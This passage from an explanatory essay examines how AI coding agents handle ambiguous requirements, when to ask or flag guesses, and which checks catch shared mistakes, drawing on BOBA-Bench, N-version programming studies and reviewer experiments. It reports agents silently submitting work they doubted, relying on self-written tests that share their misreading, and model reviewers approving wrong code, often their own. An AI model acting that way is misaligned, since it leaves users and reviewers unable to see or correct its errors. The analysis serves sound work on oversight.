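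Two of the models also did the tasks under two other conditions, one with no client to ask and the other with the full requirements from the start. The figures are the share of tasks on which the software passed every test.

| Model | No client | After asking questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary work. The tests expected particular commands, inputs and outputs that an agent without a client often could not have known, so some programs in the first column may have failed over details that a real client would have accepted. Li and colleagues also told the agents to clarify critical details before starting. Their results show how much asking can help, but the low rates in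 *AM-Bench* suggest that agents often don't ask.

An agent can misunderstand the answer to its question. Li and colleagues gave each agent a separate written test on the requirements, using a copy of the conversation so that the questions couldn't help it build the software. The nine models got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained wrong. An answer therefore lowers q, the chance of a wrong decision, without bringing it to zero. If it lowers q from 20% to 5%, waiting an hour is worthwhile when the decision affects at least 27 places in the code, instead of 20. The answer to a simple question such as "seconds or milliseconds?" should lower q further.

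Early questions seem to catch most missing requirements, but not all. Li and colleagues found that, in the real conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements absent from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, possibly after work had begun. Similarly, the agent with the timeouts can't ask about bare numbers until it has found one.

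Agents can also learn to ask fewer and better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes Clariti, a model trained to favour questions that affect the task and that the user can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate on underspecified programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Some tests now penalise needless questions. *CONTRA* includes 80 fully specified tasks alongside 419 underspecified ones, and any question about a fully specified task lowers a method's score.

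All these experiments vary how much information a task contains, but not how many places a guess affects. They therefore can't show whether an agent is more likely to ask about a guess that affects 40 timeouts than about a guess that affects one.

### Questions and flags that people read

People delegate work to an agent so that they don't have to attend to it. A user who starts the 400 changes in the evening and finds in the morning that the agent stopped at change 12 has gained little. Frequent questions can also make each question less useful. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of confirming everything. A user who has approved 30 harmless requests in a row may approve "treat bare timeouts as milliseconds?" without reading it. The wrong interpretation then has the user's formal approval, so a later reviewer is less likely to question it.

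An agent that guesses silently avoids all this, but the user doesn't know there was a choice and so can't correct it, even if they have known the unit for years and could have answered in five seconds. Some agents do notice the problem first, like the one in Wang and Zhang's study that doubted its own design and submitted it anyway. It could have told the user about its doubt in one sentence.

Combining the second and third responses works well for most ambiguous cases in a batch. The agent can send one question, continue with the clear calls, and, if no answer has come by the end, make a reversible choice for the ambiguous ones and flag it. In the morning, the user finds 360 finished calls, 40 provisional ones and a question. Waiting is better when a wrong guess could do irreversible harm, for example if the agent is about to run the new code on customers' accounts.

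A flag helps only if somebody reads it before relying on the work. When Mehta had agents state their interpretation before editing, success rates barely changed, but nobody was there to correct the agents. A long list of flags can fail the same way a long series of questions can. The 2,327 markers in the Bun port would have been far too many for a pull request description, although a search could find every one.

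It therefore makes sense to leave small doubts as comments in the code and show the reviewer only the serious ones, chosen by roughly the same q × n × c. For the timeouts, a good flag might read, "40 calls pass a number with no unit, and I found nothing that specifies the unit. I treated them as milliseconds. If they are seconds, setting BARE_TIMEOUT_UNIT to 1000 will correct them." A reviewer can then fix all 40 calls in a minute, or ask a colleague if they don't know the unit. Most reviewers would overlook a flag that read "Assumed existing timeout values are correct", even though it describes the same decision.

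## Which checks can find a shared mistake

An agent that doesn't notice an ambiguity won't ask about it or flag it, so a reviewer has to find the mistake in the finished work. A check can find a systematic error only if it doesn't rely on the misreading that caused it. The most convenient reviewer is another language model, or the same one again, and it may misread the same thing. If the agent and its reviewer both take a timeout of 30, written without a unit, to mean milliseconds, the reviewer will approve all 40 wrong timeouts.

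### Seven ways to check the timeouts

This table starts with the check most likely to share the agent's reading.

| Check | Does it share the misreading? | Result for the 40 timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the agent writes | Yes, because the expected values come from the same reading | They expect 30 milliseconds and pass |
| The same model in the same conversation | Very probably, because its context contains change 12 and every edit that followed it | It probably approves them |
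| The same model in a fresh context | As often as the model misreads a bare number afresh | It helps if the misreading is occasional |
| A different model | Probably less often, but it sees the same bare number | It has a better chance, especially if it opens the file with the comment |
| The project's existing tests | No | They pass, because the simulated network replies at once |
| Comparison with the old program's behaviour | No, because the old program waits 30 seconds | It exposes the error whenever a reply takes longer than 30 milliseconds |
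| A person who knows the intended unit | No | They see the error in the first bare 30 they read |

A check has to be independent of the agent's misreading and also exercise the behaviour that went wrong. Programmers wrote the existing tests before the run, so the tests can't contain the misreading, but they miss the error because they never make the program wait. Comparing the old program with the new one would also miss the error if both ran on the simulated network.

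Like voting, checking with a fresh copy of the same model helps only if the model usually reads the number correctly. The more often the model misreads the number, the more likely it is that the original run made the error and that the fresh copy will repeat it.

### Twenty requests with nobody checking

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, published in November 2026, Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon measured what happens without an outside check. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers made. Hidden tests, taken from those the developers added at the time, determine whether the agent succeeded.

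The agent begins each request in a new conversation, working on the code that earlier requests left behind. Nobody tells it whether that code passed. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, eight attempts at every chain. An attempt completed the chain if the final code passed all the hidden tests. On average, the models completed the chain in 51% of attempts, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. They got through all 20 requests without a failure in only 39% of attempts.

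The paper's abstract contrasts the 51% with a 95% success rate for requests taken one at a time. But in its main results, the success rate for requests inside the chains is between 66% and 84%, depending on the model. The 95% appears to come from runs that started from the developers' own code, where the models completed 93% to 97% of requests. Inside a chain, a request counts as complete only if the agent has also repaired any failures left over from earlier requests.

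Suppose an agent gets request 5 of 20 wrong, never repairs it, and does the other 19 perfectly. Requests 5 to 20 all count as incomplete, so the agent scores 4 out of 20. Across the ten models, agents left an old failure in place without breaking anything new on 18.3% of requests. They introduced a new failure on 8.6% and finished with every test passing on 73.0%.

Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether agents' code is harder to build on. They took points in the chains where all earlier tests passed and gave each model the same next request twice, once on its own code and once on the developers'. Each model's two success rates were within 4 percentage points of each other, and the rate on the agent's code was 1 point lower on average.

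Five models failed the next request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time when they built on code containing a missed mistake, compared with 4% to 17% after correct work. The gap is partly because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. When three of the models tried the same requests on the developers' code, they failed 6% to 14% of the time, which still leaves a difference of 9 to 19 points. For one of the three, Claude Fable 5, the difference could be chance.

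BOBA-Bench measures how agents build on mistakes that nobody caught. It doesn't measure how often agents repeat one decision, because the 20 requests in a chain ask for different things and the same ambiguous case may never come up twice. Its setup is closer to a new agent adding calls to a repository that already contains the 40 wrong timeouts. The projects are also small, and half had fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first chain began. The benchmark's best evidence about repeated errors is indirect and comes from its tests of which checks caught a mistake.

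### Agents' own tests and reviews

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, so a passing run was almost no help in predicting whether the work was right. The tests may still have been useful, since an agent may have used them to find and fix other errors before submitting. But 59% of the mistakes that remained were submitted after a passing test run.

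In one example, request 8 added three decorators, which are labels placed above a function, to cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Two of them could each turn a function into a command without the others. Request 9 asked for all three to work when stacked on one function and did not mention using one alone. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve. It found that the decorators had arrived in the latest commit, its own work on request 8, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve".

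The model then rewrote the two decorators so that they no longer worked alone. Its own checks passed because they were based on the same conclusion and used the stacked form. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed. Four of the other nine models failed the same two tests, and five got the request right.

Tests from outside the run helped more. When Cuadron and Gupta let the agent see the developers' tests for earlier requests, two models' completion rates on the next requests rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Those tests also revealed names and conventions that the hidden tests required, so checking didn't account for all of the gain.

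Agents did poorly as reviewers too. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each of those was matched with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they didn't know which model had written the code. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with about 58% of its judgments right. It accepted 92% of the correct implementations and 77% of the wrong ones.

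The strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong ones. They also accepted correct code more often when it was their own, so they seem to have favored their own reading of a request whether or not it was right. This happened even in fresh contexts, which is a good reason to rank a second copy of the agent below a different model as a reviewer.

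Some of the wrong code may have been impossible to recognise from the request alone. A judge model attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. If the same share applied to the reviewed code, the seven lenient models would still have accepted more than 70% of the other wrong implementations.

### Reviewers who had the original program

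Accounts of large code migrations report far better results from reviewing agents. In the Bun port, two agents checked every translated file, and the finished program passed the full test suite. Anthropic recommends this kind of adversarial review, in which separate agents look for faults in the work. Both sets of results can be right, because the reviewers had different information and looked for different errors.

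Bun's reviewers could compare the new code with the original Zig file, which showed what the new code was supposed to do. The BOBA-Bench reviewers had a written request but no correct version to compare with. In the timeout example, a reviewer with the old network function's source code could see that it counts in seconds, while one with only the instruction to update the calls would just see that the value was still 30.

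The errors in BOBA-Bench were probably harder to find as well, because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, usually after running tests. Bun's reviewers read first drafts that nobody had compiled, and drafts like that contain many obvious mistakes.

Success also meant different things in the Bun port and BOBA-Bench. The account of the Bun port describes the outcome of the whole project, which depended on the compiler, the test suite and many rounds of repair as well as the reviewers. Nobody reports how many faulty files the reviewers approved, or how the port would have turned out without them. BOBA-Bench counted every wrong approval and wrong rejection. A researcher could measure how much the original program helps by giving the same reviewers the same files with and without it.

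### What an outside verdict repaired

The agents needed very little information to fix some of their mistakes. In one experiment, Cuadron and Gupta returned to the point where a model had submitted wrong work and told it that external verification had failed, without saying why. Five models repaired 29% to 45% of these mistakes in one try. After a successful repair, the models failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time, about as often as after work that was right from the start. After an unsuccessful repair, they failed it 23% to 31% of the time.

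In the full benchmark, one such message after each failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked by 3 to 9 points.

Naming the failed tests helped more than repeating the message. The table shows the share of mistakes that two models repaired.

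| Model | One bare message | Up to eight bare messages | One message naming the failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 53.9% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.5% | 58.7% | 46.8% |

One message that named the failed tests helped about as much as three that didn't. Cuadron and Gupta argue that a bare rejection leaves the agent relying on its own belief about what it built, while a test name gives it a fact to work from. In the timeout example, an agent told only that verification failed may reread 400 edits and still assume every 30 means milliseconds. If it is told that `test_slow_server_reply` failed, it has good reason to look at the timeouts and check how long the program waits.

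The verdicts in these experiments came from hidden tests, but a real check will sometimes reject correct work. When the researchers randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, two models' completion fell by at most 2 points. When they rejected half, most of the benefit disappeared.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, engineers try to get independent checks by having several teams write the same program separately. A voting system then takes the majority answer. The method assumes that the programs will fail independently, so that two of them seldom fail on the same input.

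In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

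The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed about 1% of the tests. Given each program's failure rate, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed all of them too. Checking the Virginia program against the Irvine one could have exposed those failures only where the two gave different wrong answers.

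About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson had refined the specification after an earlier experiment, and they pointed to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, as the cause of the shared faults. People can therefore share a mistake even when their instructions are clear, and a number with no unit can be another cause of shared mistakes.

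Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misstating what it had done. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the original specification to agents built from five harnesses and 23 models, and had them write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. On a million further tests, two or more of those 48 failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

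Most of the failures had one cause. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs worked out the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

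Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But one very poor program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the single programs averaged 173. Voting protected against the poor program but did much less about the shared mistake. About 32% of the possible trios still failed some tests, because two of the three programs could be wrong on the same test.

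*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to use different models. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems, and the researchers compared the reliability gained by majority voting with the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Votes among five programs by the same model achieved 24% of the possible gain, while votes among programs from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Many of these models are small or old by now, but the problems had precise specifications, so the models failed together even without ambiguous instructions.

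Models also share wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on large collections of questions with fixed answers and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This happened more often with pairs of accurate models than with weaker pairs. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the stronger models had more distinctive failures. These two studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, though only on about a dozen questions.

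In BOBA-Bench, when two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected if the positions were unrelated. Hard requests probably explain much of that overlap. Whatever the cause, a model from another company is a better reviewer than a copy of the agent, but its approval adds much less confidence than an independent check would.

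### Comparing behaviour and sampling by kind

A team can get a more independent check by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and investigating every difference. For the timeouts, a tester could connect both programs to a server that never replies and time how long each call waits. At 40 places, the old program would wait about a thousand times as long as the new one. Timing the wait is safer than having the agent write a script to compare the timeout values, because the script might convert 30 using the same wrong unit.

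Sumner and Krieger both used this method in their ports, but neither measured how many repeated errors it caught that other checks would have missed. BOBA-Bench gives some indirect support for the method. In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the code passed all the tests for the new request and broke only earlier behaviour, so a check limited to the new request would have accepted it.

The comparison needs an old program that still runs, and it can't catch bugs copied from that program. If the team wanted the behaviour to change, the comparison also produces many harmless differences. Somebody then has to separate these from the mistakes, and a model that shares the agent's misreading could put all 40 timeouts in the wrong group.

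A reviewer who has time to read only a few changes is better off choosing one or two of each kind, because a small random sample can miss a rare kind. For example, a script can sort the calls by how the old code wrote the timeout, such as a bare number, a named variable or a calculation. A reviewer who reads one of each is then certain to see a bare 30.

The agent should sort the calls by visible features of the old code. If it sorts them by meaning, it may file the bare numbers under "already in milliseconds" and hide the question of whether they are. The examples should go to somebody who knows the old function, because the reviewer has to recognise the error. Sampling by kind is a poor way to find scattered slips, because it leaves most of the changes unread. The method is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it on agents' work.

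The same applies to reviewing a list of decisions before reading any code. Like a good flag, each entry would give the agent's reading, the number of places it affects and the evidence for it. A list written by the agent will omit any decision it never noticed making. A script can fill some of the gaps by grouping the edits in the diff, which would show that 360 timeouts were multiplied by 1,000 and 40 stayed the same. The reviewer can then ask why the 40 are different, even if the agent never considered that.
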